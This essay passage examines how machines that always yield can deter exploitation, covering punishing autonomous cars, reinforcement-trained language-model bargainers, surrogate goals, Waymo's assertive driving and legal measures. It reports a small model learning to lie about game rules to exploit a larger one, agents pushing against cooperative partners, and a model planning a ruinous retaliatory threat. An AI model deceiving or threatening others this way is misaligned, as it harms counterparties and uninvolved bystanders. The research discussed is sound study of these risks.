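Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out how a car could choose such a punishment. They started from the *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits to the policy that gives it the best outcome, given that a follower will respond in whatever way suits the follower best.

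A *Stackelberg punishment* is the policy that is best for the leader among those that hold the follower's payoff at or below a cap. The leader chooses the policy π that maximises

V_leader(π, M(π)), subject to V_follower(π, M(π)) ≤ θ,

where M(π) is the follower's best response to π, V is a side's average payoff, and θ is the cap. A lower cap means a harsher punishment, and the leader looks for the cheapest way to deliver it.

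The software finds this policy by working backwards from the end of the game, much as Sequential Chicken does. For each state of the game, it records which pairs of payoffs the leader could bring about, and at the start it picks the pair with the highest payoff for the leader that stays within the cap. Even a toy problem, in which two cars each had four possible positions and made ten decisions, had about 2.6 million states to work through. The method is also efficient only when the two sides take turns and the result of every move is certain, which isn't true of traffic.

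### The one-lane bridge

Cooper and colleagues tried the idea in an online game. A person and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. The person played 20 rounds and had the right of way in half of them. Each round earned the person 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to get across.

For 18 participants, the car was cautious. It waited when the person had the right of way. When the car had the right of way, it tried to cross, but backed off the bridge if the person drove on. For another 37, the car behaved the same way until the person bullied it. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge first and crawled across, blocking the person for 18 seconds. If the person then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating.

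The 18 seconds came from setting the cap at two cents. With no cap, the policy that earned the car most was to cross first every time, whoever had the right of way, so a car built only to maximise its own payoff would have been a bully too. The harshest punishment was to block the bridge for ever, which would have left the car stuck as well. (The paper also lists yielding as the car's policy for caps of 12 cents or more. By its own definition the car would still cross first, because a looser cap gives it no reason to earn less.)

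In the simplified payoffs behind the policy, a person earned about 12 cents by crossing first, 10 by waiting for a car that crossed at normal speed, and 2 in a punishing round. The averages below use these figures and assume that a bully waits out each punishment and then starts again.

| How the person drives | Cents per round with the cautious car | Cents per round with the punishing car |
|---|---|---|
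| Respects the right of way | 11 | 11 |
| Pushes at every opportunity | 12 | 8.7 |

Bullying the cautious car was worth about 20 cents over the whole game, which was enough to encourage it. About 15% of participants never bullied the car. The rest were 16 people in the cautious car's group, all of whom bullied it again, and 31 in the other group, who met a punishing car in the round after their first offence. Of those 31, 14 never bullied again. A difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 500 experiments.

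One participant who met the cautious car called it "completely submissive" and admitted to acting purely out of self-interest. Only 32% of the participants who met that car described their own driving as fair, compared with 73% of those who met the punishing car. People seem to have known they were taking advantage, and did it anyway until they were penalized for it. Participants didn't resent the punishing car much, since 85% described its driving as fair, compared with 91% for the cautious car.

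### Was it the punishment or the horn?

The car that punished people also honked while someone was bullying it and throughout the punishing round. The honking could have stopped some people even without the delay, by embarrassing them or making them realize that they had broken a rule. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects.

Comments in their exit survey point to the delay. One participant first noticed how easy it was to barge through for extra cash, then found that the gain "was quickly lost in the next round". But the horn probably helped the delay to work. The researchers found informally that without it, people did not understand why the car was behaving that way. Someone who sees only a slow car has no reason to connect it with their own driving. A third group, with a car that honked but never retaliated, would have shown how much the horn does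 by itself.

The count of 17 people who bullied the car again overstates the problem, because it includes people who did it only twice along with those who did it ten times, and most of the punished group stopped after a few rounds. A second attempt is a sensible way to check whether the slow round was a coincidence. Anyone who continued after that was losing money, so they had either failed to connect the slow rounds to their bullying or cared more about winning than about the cents.

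A machine could stop punishing people like that. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) describes software agents that scale each punishment to the offence and punish a player less often if earlier punishments haven't changed that player's behaviour. This avoids pointless retaliation, but it also rewards stubbornness, because a bully who understands the rule can put up with a few punishments and then push freely.

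### Strangers, mistakes and bystanders

The offender on the bridge always came back for the next round, but a driver who cuts off a robotaxi in a city may not meet that car again for years. In the game, pushing gained the offender about two cents and being punished cost about nine, so retaliation deters a self-interested person only if the chance of facing it is above about 22%. If the chance is 1%, the delay has to be more than 100 times as long as the time saved. Two cents was worth four seconds, so the car would have to block the bridge for almost seven minutes, which would also delay its own passenger.

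A fleet could make retaliation more likely by letting any of its cars retaliate for any other. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) simulates punishment both by the victim and by agents who had no part in the original game. Agents lose reputation if they punish a cooperator. But each simulated population had only five members, so an offender was easy to find. Robotaxis would have to recognise drivers' number plates and pedestrians' faces. Even then, it isn't obvious how a car could delay a pedestrian who has already crossed the road, and making the next crossing difficult would again mean refusing to yield.

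One mistake can also set off a series of retaliations. Suppose two cars both follow the bridge rule, and one wrongly decides that the other took its turn. At their next meeting it blocks the bridge. If the other car had the right of way that time, it will count the block as an offence and retaliate at the meeting after, and the first car may then retaliate for that. When each car has the right of way half the time, every punishment has an even chance of provoking another, so one mistake leads to two punishments on average. If cars treated every punishment as an offence, the retaliation would continue until another mistake ended it.

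It helps to forgive some offences. If both cars ignored half of them, a mistake would lead to an average of only two thirds of a punishment. A bully would still expect to lose four and a half cents for a gain of two, so pushing would still be unprofitable. A wrongful punishment is also far less serious here than under a policy of occasionally not braking, since somebody who strayed onto the bridge by accident loses 18 seconds.

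Retaliation can harm people who did nothing to provoke it. A car blocking a real bridge would delay everyone queuing at both ends, along with a passenger who may have had nothing to do with the earlier encounter. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), a study of language models that share a limited resource, gives a much worse example. One model planned to use at most eight units a turn and warn the others that, if anyone ever took more, it would use 40 units every turn from then on. The plan scored 0.95 out of 1 for deterrence, but a single offence by one agent would drain the resource for all of them, and the offender could do nothing afterwards to fix it.

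Another, more basic weakness of blocking is that it works only if the car reaches the bridge first. If an angry driver gets there at the same moment, one of them has to back down. Nobody could be hurt in the online game, and Cooper and colleagues leave open how a punishing policy would work alongside a real car's safety systems. Delay seems better suited to settings where the same parties deal with the machine repeatedly and can't collide with it, as is the case with a lot of software.

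### Training language models to reciprocate

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to exploit others and another to resist exploitation. Their main test was a ten-round game about sharing ten coins. In each round, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth ten points each to the player with the winning hand and one point each to the other. Each player sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests.

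The pair does best if both tell the truth and all ten coins go to the player who values them more. Together they then earn 100 points a round, and each averages 50 because the player who values the coins more varies between rounds. If both always ask for everything, they split the coins evenly and average 27.5 points each.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat moves that earned it a high score. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to win at the larger one's expense, and the gap kept growing. One of its tricks was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore ask for less, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Another small model learned to exploit GPT-5 nano in the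 same way, though the researchers ran that experiment only once.

GPT-OSS-120B showed at least as much gullibility as deference. It gave up coins because it accepted an obviously false statement, which makes it more like a spoofed trading algorithm than a car that stops for a pedestrian. Piche and colleagues had also set it to reason as little as possible, and in the example they examined, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether the other player might be lying. More reasoning might have been enough to protect it. Still, an opponent who can practise against a fixed model may find a weakness its developers never noticed.

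Piche and colleagues adapted a method called *Advantage Alignment* to train agents that resist this. In reinforcement learning, a move's *advantage* is how much better things turned out after it than they usually do. Ordinary training encourages moves with a high advantage for the model itself. The researchers used ordinary training on models from several companies, with each playing against copies of itself, and all of them became greedy. In the coin game, the models were honest about their hands and then asked for all the coins anyway.

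Advantage Alignment adds a second term. Leaving out some discounting, the credit a move receives is

own advantage + *w* × (the other side's advantage) × (the sum of one's own earlier advantages),

where *w* sets the strength of the new term and recent rounds count for more in the sum. Suppose a generous move costs the agent 2 and gains the other side 5, and *w* is 1. If the agent has been doing well, with a past sum of +1, the credit is −2 + 5 = 3, so training encourages generosity. If it has been doing badly, with a past sum of −1, the credit is −2 − 5 = −7, and training discourages it. An agent therefore learns to be kind when things have been going well for it and harsh when they haven't, without anyone writing a rule about retaliation.

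The next table shows average points per round in the coin game and in a similar game about dividing hats, books and balls, where the players see each other's values and send no messages. The scores in each cell are in the same order as the agents in the row label.

| Who plays whom | Dividing objects | Sharing coins |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Reciprocating, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
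| Two reciprocating agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Reciprocating, always cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

A greedy player did very well against an agent that always cooperated. Against a reciprocating agent, it got only 86.5 points in the objects game, well below the 109.8 it could have had by reciprocating. Piche and colleagues then trained a new agent against fixed reciprocating agents, as the small Qwen model had been trained against GPT-OSS-120B. The new agent found no way to exploit them and learned to cooperate. The bridge experiment showed something similar with people, but this evidence is in one way stronger because the new agent was actively searching for a weakness.

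The last row of the table shows a drawback. When the other side always cooperated, the reciprocating agents took more than their share, so they had learned to push a little as well as to hold firm. A related training method went further in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), where a language model trained to steer its opponent's learning in repeated chicken soon swerved much less often and forced the opponent to settle for the worse role. Anyone training an agent to resist bullies would need to test it against pushovers as well as bullies.

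Advantage Alignment is also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended with greedy agents. All three runs with the same settings on Olmo, a model from a different developer, broke down and produced garbled text. The researchers studied only two-player games, so an agent never had to work out which of several players had wronged it.

Telling an ordinary model to play tit for tat would be much simpler. This worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where copying the opponent's last move takes no judgement. But it did not produce reliable cooperation in the two sharing games, where an agent first has to decide whether a request for seven coins was greedy or fair.

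Punishment also works only on a counterparty that responds to it, and some language models may not. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people choose how many tokens to contribute to a group and can pay to punish one another. Allowing punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of language models playing in their place. Models punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next, so they seem unlikely to start feuds, but retaliating against them would not keep them in line.

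### Surrogate goals

*Surrogate goals* are meant to limit the damage when someone carries out a threat, whereas retaliation is meant to stop people from making threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named them a year later.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) explains the idea with an example of two businesses. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. Bob has given his agent the extra goal of caring as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is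 just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she goes ahead, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose leaving a market costs Bob $300, a hostile campaign costs him $1,000, and his agent gives in to four threats out of ten. Alice carries out the other six. If all ten are threats to run a hostile campaign, Bob loses $1,200 from giving in and $6,000 from the campaigns. If all ten are threats to burn money, he loses only the $1,200. Alice wins four concessions and spends $600 in both cases, so bullying is equally profitable for her, and Bob benefits only from the threats that fail.

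This is deliberate. Simply becoming harder to threaten would leave threateners worse off, and Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that they might punish anyone who tried it. If the surrogate goal leaves them no worse off, they have no reason to object.

The idea suits negotiating agents much better than it suits cars. A pedestrian who steps into the road isn't making a demand that he could back with a harmless threat instead. The car yields to avoid injuring him, so for the idea to work, he would have to agree to treat some imitation of a collision as real.

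### Can language models treat a harmless threat as a real one?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model could follow Bob's instruction. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. A successful method would make the model give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one, without changing the rest of its behaviour.

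Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked badly. *Fine-tuning*, or further training on examples of the right response, came closest to the target. A three-step procedure did almost as well. One copy of the model checks whether the message contains a money-burning threat, another rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and a third responds to the rewritten version without being told about the change. This prevents the model from reasoning that it can safely refuse because burning money harms nobody.

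The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. To test whether it made the model give too much weight to saving banknotes, the researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. The procedure changed the model's choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. It failed in one case, because GPT-3.5 refused to write out a threat so often that the team got answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

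In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, a more worrying result for anyone who uses a language model to bargain. The researchers had to add instructions to prevent this. They suspect that the text models learn from contains few pointless threats, since people rarely threaten someone with something that person wouldn't mind. Other models never gave in to any threat until the researchers changed the prompt. The trials used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others of that generation, including Claude 3 Opus, so current models may not behave in either way.

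These tests covered only the target's behavior. No threatener took part, so nobody knows whether one would switch to burning money. Each scenario also had an obvious harmless equivalent and only two possible answers. If Bob's agent could respond to hostile advertisements by running friendly ones, it is unclear how it should respond to the burning of money instead.

### Why would a threatener switch?

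Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent cares about money being burned. People usually judge what others care about from their actions, so an agent that spent money protecting its surrogate goal would be convincing. But Bob doesn't want it to waste his money on that. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, sees this as a conflict between making the surrogate goal credible and keeping it from interfering with what Bob wants, and hopes that AI systems will become transparent enough for others to check their goals directly.

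*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that other players can check afterwards by watching the game, such as a promise never to take a certain action. Bob's promise is harder to check this way. If his agent gives in to four threats out of ten, a single refusal doesn't show whether it would also have refused the real threat.

Alice may also know things that Bob doesn't, such as a cheap way to place advertisements. Bob could allow for this by having his agent treat $90 of burnt money like $100 of hostile advertising, so that burning money is still the better choice for her if she gets a small discount on the advertisements. But this also makes it cheaper to threaten him, so he may receive more threats.

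The deepest problem is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss or there is no longer a loss to bear. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, points out that people may bargain harder once they expect a breakdown to be harmless. Since Bob loses nothing when Alice burns her money, he would like his agent to refuse every time. If Alice suspects that he has told it to, she will go back to threatening him with advertisements. So Bob has to leave his agent as willing to give in as it was before, and find a way to prove it to Alice.

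## Can driving style, concealment or law supply the firmness?

Companies and governments also have simpler tools than randomised braking or surrogate goals. A company can make its cars drive more assertively or hide that they are driverless, and a government can penalise people who push.

### Waymo's change of style

For years, when a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign at the same time, the Waymo would let the other car go first. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, reported in June that the cars had started to roll forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Human drivers do this all the time, although it is technically illegal. By December, people were telling The Wall Street Journal about Waymos that passed other cars more closely than a person would. At one multilane four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its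 turn.

Chris Ludwick, the Waymo manager who wanted the cars to be less disruptive and more "confidently assertive", said the company could not have expanded in San Francisco's busy streets without the change. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either, and Waymos now go round the truck. One regular passenger had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture.

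Nobody is pushing in either case. The Journal compares the cars to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of, but that comparison is the reporter's, and Ludwick's stated reasons are about traffic.

His colleague David Margines argues that assertive cars are more predictable, because they do what people expect of other drivers, and that the cars have become safer as a result. SFist had not seen the data behind the safety claim. As the earlier argument showed, predictability can also be a weakness, but that applies to a car that predictably waits, which invites others to go first, and not to one that predictably takes its turn.

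A car can become firmer in this way and still brake for everyone. At a four-way stop, a hesitant car leaves a few seconds in which someone else can take its turn. If it sets off promptly, anyone who still wants to go first has to drive into an occupied junction. This is a small example of Schelling's advantage of committing first, but it doesn't help when someone is already standing in front of the car.

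Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco resident, was in a crosswalk when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. He was already out of its way, so the car wasn't deterring him from anything. But he concluded that Waymo had made its software more aggressive, and he liked the cars better before. If that conclusion makes him more careful next time, the company has gained some deterrence without refusing to yield to anybody.

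Some of the new behaviour was illegal. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for making a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, also blames the new style for a Waymo that drove past a red light into a police standoff, but offers no evidence of a connection. A timid car could also misread a police scene. The reports in a complaint to the state's utilities regulator (CPUC, 2026), which include a federal investigation into Waymos' illegal behaviour around school buses, don't establish a connection to the new style either.

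### Has anyone stopped pushing?

Neither manager gave any figures on whether other people now push less. The 2026 study by IIHS, the insurers' research institute, doesn't measure this either, because it counts crashes and most pushes lead to nothing worse than braking.

Other research suggests that a firmer driving style could have mixed effects. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some participants found the automated cars more assertive or harder to read than human drivers. Everyone who noticed a difference changed how they drove. About half let the automated cars go ahead, while the rest sped up to merge in front of them. An assertive car may therefore end up competing with some drivers to go first when a milder car would not.

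It also matters who is pushing. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* compared aggressive, moderate and defensive drivers meeting automated cars that drove more defensively than the average person. Only the aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of an automated car than of a human driver. Moderate drivers felt more anxious around the automated car and were more likely to behave aggressively, which the researchers attribute to differences in driving style, such as automated cars slowing down more often than people expect. A less hesitant car might calm the moderate drivers even if it didn't deter the aggressive ones.

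Better evidence may come from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules in April 2026 that require companies to report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If people push less, hard braking per mile should fall. But it would also fall if people pushed just as often and the software learned to brake earlier and more gently, so the figures would need checking against video.

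### Tesla's aggressive modes

Tesla lets the driver choose how aggressively its Full Self-Driving software behaves, though a person behind the wheel must still supervise it. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* reports that Tesla describes "Mad Max" as driving faster and changing lanes more often than "Hurry", the next mode down. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* adds that the mode first appeared in testing in 2018 and Tesla withdrew it after a public outcry.

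When Tesla's "Mad Max" mode returned in October 2025, some drivers said on social media that it broke speed limits, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for more information. Shepardson (2025), in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*, notes that NHTSA had already begun investigating 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving that month. Condon and Ott (2025), in *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes*, write that the investigation covers 58 reported incidents, including cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and nearly two dozen injuries. The investigation concerns the software in general, so it provides little evidence of how dangerous Mad Max mode is.

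Mad Max makes a car push other drivers more than it makes the car hold firm when they push. A car that speeds and weaves through traffic gets its owner home sooner by making other people brake. NHTSA said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for obeying traffic law (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025). If the law works that way in practice, a manufacturer can sell aggressive driving while its customers are legally responsible for it. Waymo can't shift responsibility this way because its cars have nobody in the driver's seat.

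Competition could make this worse, for example if two manufacturers' cars both play chicken. Charles Fox told the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart that, in informal conversations, a carmaker with a masculine, assertive brand had shown interest in programming its cars to match. Transport Systems Catapult, a British research centre, warned them that if automated cars could exceed the speed limit by a small tolerance, the tolerance would become the new limit, because manufacturers would compete to make their cars attractive. Motorists might well welcome faster automated cars. In a survey of 2,201 motorists by the RAC, a motoring organisation, 68% supported letting automated cars exceed the limit, within the tolerance police already allow, if this helped traffic flow.

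### Hiding the machine

In 2016 Volvo planned to test 100 self-driving cars on London's main roads, unmarked so that they would look like any other Volvo. Erik Coelingh, a senior engineer there, was "pretty sure that people will challenge them if they are marked", for instance by braking hard in front of them (Hsu, in *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars*). He had no data on this. IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying* quotes him saying that it would be scientifically interesting to mark only some of the cars, but Volvo would leave them all unmarked to be on the safe side.

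Hsu also describes a London School of Economics survey of 12,000 people in 11 European countries that gives Coelingh some support. "Combative" drivers were keener than "cooperative" drivers on sharing the road with self-driving cars, and a British focus-group member said the cars would stop "and you're just going to nip round". However, the gap may instead have arisen because cooperative drivers would miss the eye contact and small courtesies they exchange with other people.

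An unmarked machine borrows its firmness from human drivers, because a person who can't tell the two apart has to treat both as if they might not yield. With the payoffs from the laboratory game, pushing is worthwhile only if the other side holds firm less than 60% of the time. Suppose human drivers hold firm 70% of the time, machines always yield, and machines make up a share *m* of traffic. A person who meets an unmarked car then faces a chance of 0.7(1 − *m*) that it will hold firm, so pushing pays when

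0.7(1 − *m*) < 0.6, which simplifies to *m* > 1/7.

Making self-driving cars look like human-driven ones protects them completely while they make up less than one seventh of traffic, or about 14%. Above that share, people gain by pushing against every car, including the human-driven ones. If the self-driving cars are marked, people push only against them, whatever their share. The table shows what self-interested people would do in 100 encounters.

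| Machines' share of traffic | Machines unmarked | Machines marked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nobody pushes | People push against 10 machines and nobody crashes |
| 20% | People push against all 100 cars, and 56 crash | People push against 20 machines and nobody crashes |

All 56 crashes involve human drivers, who hold firm in 70% of their 80 encounters. So the company that hides its machines protects its own passengers at first and later endangers other people, much as Karpus and colleagues feared. Each company would also prefer to keep its own cars hidden whatever the others did, so companies are unlikely to stop voluntarily when the total passes the threshold.

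The figure of one seventh depends on how often human drivers hold firm, so it is not a forecast. In the laboratory, people pushed against a human partner only 31% of the time, and if real drivers pushed that rarely, pushing would be worthwhile even with no machines on the road. The critical share is 1 − *t*/*h*, where *t* is the threshold for deterrence and *h* is how often human drivers hold firm. For a crash penalty of 9,950 points, *t* was 0.3%. If one human driver in 300 fails to notice a pedestrian, the critical share is 10%, and if one in 100 does, it is 70%. The calculation also assumes that human drivers don't change their behavior. If people started pushing against everybody, many drivers would probably give way more often to avoid crashes, which would encourage more pushing.

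Concealing that a car is automated may not work for long. People can recognize a robotaxi by its empty driver's seat, and can also recognize one by how it drives. Participants in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation* formed opinions about the automated cars from their driving, even without clear information about which cars were automated.

### The case for marking

People may have a right to know when they are sharing the road with a driverless vehicle. Driverless Futures, a British research project, told the law commissions that some developers oppose labelling the cars because other road users might behave differently and stop them from functioning properly. It countered with the computer scientist Toby Walsh's principle that an autonomous system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*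 (2024), most of the 37 cyclists wanted to be able to tell automated vehicles from ordinary ones, partly for safety and for accountability after an accident. A smaller group thought that signs might distract people, or preferred to treat all vehicles alike.

Mercedes-Benz fits some cars with turquoise lights that come on when the car is driving itself. The company argues for them partly because they help police tell whether a driver who isn't watching the road is breaking the law. It has a two-year exemption to test the lights in California and a permit to sell 2026 models with them in Nevada. It needs special permission because regulators are wary of new lights. American rules, for example, forbid any extra lamp that makes the required ones less effective.

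Marking can limit the damage only if the mark is reliable. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, Smith found cars in a Chinese shopping centre that had turquoise lights but only driver-assistance features, which a person has to supervise at all times. If such cars become common, somebody may step in front of one expecting the software to stop it, when stopping depends on a driver who is looking elsewhere.

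The police need to know who is driving, but that doesn't settle whether everyone else should see the mark. With a radio signal that only they could read, officers could learn who was driving without a bully learning which car to pick, though the signal wouldn't help the cyclists.

### Footage and fines

The law can deter people from pushing while the car keeps yielding to all of them. If the five seconds saved by stepping out are again worth just under three cents, a $100 fine would in principle make pushing not worthwhile if more than about one offender in 3,600 had to pay it. But people may treat such a low risk as zero, as with small risks of a crash.

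Driverless cars record what happens around them, which should make offenders easier to catch. Police can trace drivers by their number plates, but pedestrians have none, and Waymo says it doesn't use facial recognition, according to Police1. Police could run the footage through their own software, but that would create a system for identifying anyone who walks past a driverless taxi, just to save the taxi five seconds.

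Waymo's cameras already help with other kinds of policing. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reports that Los Angeles police obtained Waymo footage to investigate a hit-and-run by a human driver. The cameras also record passengers. In July 2026 Waymo alerted police in San Mateo, California, to suspected criminal activity by two teenagers riding in one of its cars, and officers removed them from it (Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026)). Yet Waymo refused to give Sherman Watson its footage after the attack on him, and cameras deter little if the company decides case by case who may see the recordings.

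Existing law deals better with damage than with delay. San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists four counts of ordinary vandalism. In Britain, London Reconnections' *Law Commission asks if driverless cars can nudge pedestrians* quotes the law commissions' consultation, which recognised that pedestrians "may take advantage" of cars that always stop. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart made recommendations on wrongful interference in 2022, which include tampering with a vehicle and causing danger to road users. Those categories fit covering a car's sensors better than standing in its way.

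An offence of obstructing a driverless car would fill this gap, but it would be easy to write too broadly. It would have to exempt people who cross slowly, have fallen over, or are using their right of way at a crosswalk. The children whom Millard-Ball imagined playing basketball in the street would again have to move out of the way. In places that have decriminalised jaywalking, the new offence would also bring back part of the old one for the benefit of driverless cars.

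Other people's disapproval is a milder check. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, argue that the usual case for expecting pedestrians to bully automated vehicles leaves it out. In a virtual reality study, they had 36 people decide whether to jaywalk, and varied the type of vehicle, the money at stake and the kind of social control. Participants jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles, so ordinary social pressure doesn't seem to have removed the difference.

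### Staff who can move the car

People gain less by blocking a car if someone can get it moving again. A Waymo passenger can call the emergency services through the app, but according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, nearly all of passengers' tools are indirect. A trained remote driver who could reverse away from two men in the road would have much the same options as a human taxi driver, and would not need to threaten to hit anyone.

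California's new rules set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants. They also require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. Neither deadline applies when a frightened passenger presses the help button.

Someone may also have to come in person, for example to take a traffic cone off the bonnet. In August 2026, companies had no legal duty to send help when their cars caused an obstruction, and *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) argued for a state bill on the subject. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists civil penalties of up to $5,000 or $10,000 per violation. By October, the state had a rule that penalizes companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California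 will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026).

Faster remote help would shorten long standoffs, so people who block cars for fun or to reach a passenger would gain less from doing it. But a driver who takes a Waymo's turn at a stop sign is gone before a remote worker could look at the screen. Remote help also means more monitoring, since staff may view live video during a trip in urgent cases.

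### When the operator answers for the car

Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thinks the car put someone at risk. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit. The officers in San Bruno, by contrast, could only talk to a Waymo employee through the car's speaker.

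The notices are not fines, and the law behind them doesn't define a punishment, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*. The DMV's power to restrict a fleet's size, speed or location is a much stronger sanction. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the stoppage to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The ban therefore shows how much a company can lose when its cars misjudge a situation, but it isn't evidence against assertive driving.

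These rules discourage the operator from bending the law but don't deter the person who pushes. A human driver who makes a rolling start may never get a ticket, but a fleet that makes one at every crosswalk gives the police thousands of chances to write a notice. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a British charity, told the law commissions that it was hard to see how a manufacturer could escape liability after a collision if it had deliberately programmed a car to break the law. Singapore's guidance offers companies partial relief by ranking the rules of the road, with safety first and traffic flow second. It covers cases such as crossing a double white line to pass an illegally parked car, which is the same problem as Ludwick's delivery truck.

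### Who bears the risk

| Measure | Can the car still yield to everyone? | Who bears most of the risk or cost | Whom it could deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking its turn promptly | Yes, by braking late | Other road users, if it misjudges | Drivers who exploit hesitation |
| Aggressive modes | Only by giving up some of the time they save | Other road users and the owner | People who fear a crash |
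| Hiding the machine | Yes | Human drivers and those who push against them, once machines are common | Nearly everyone at first, then nobody |
| Footage and fines | Yes | People on camera or wrongly accused | Drivers with number plates, and vandals |
| Remote staff | Yes | The operator, which pays for them | People who block a car for minutes |

Prompt driving and enforcement work on different people, so a company could use both. Starting promptly helps at a stop sign, where an encounter lasts seconds and will never reach court. Footage and remote staff help when people surround the car, at which point its driving style no longer matters. Neither approach does much about an unidentified pedestrian who steps out, delays a passenger by five seconds and walks on.
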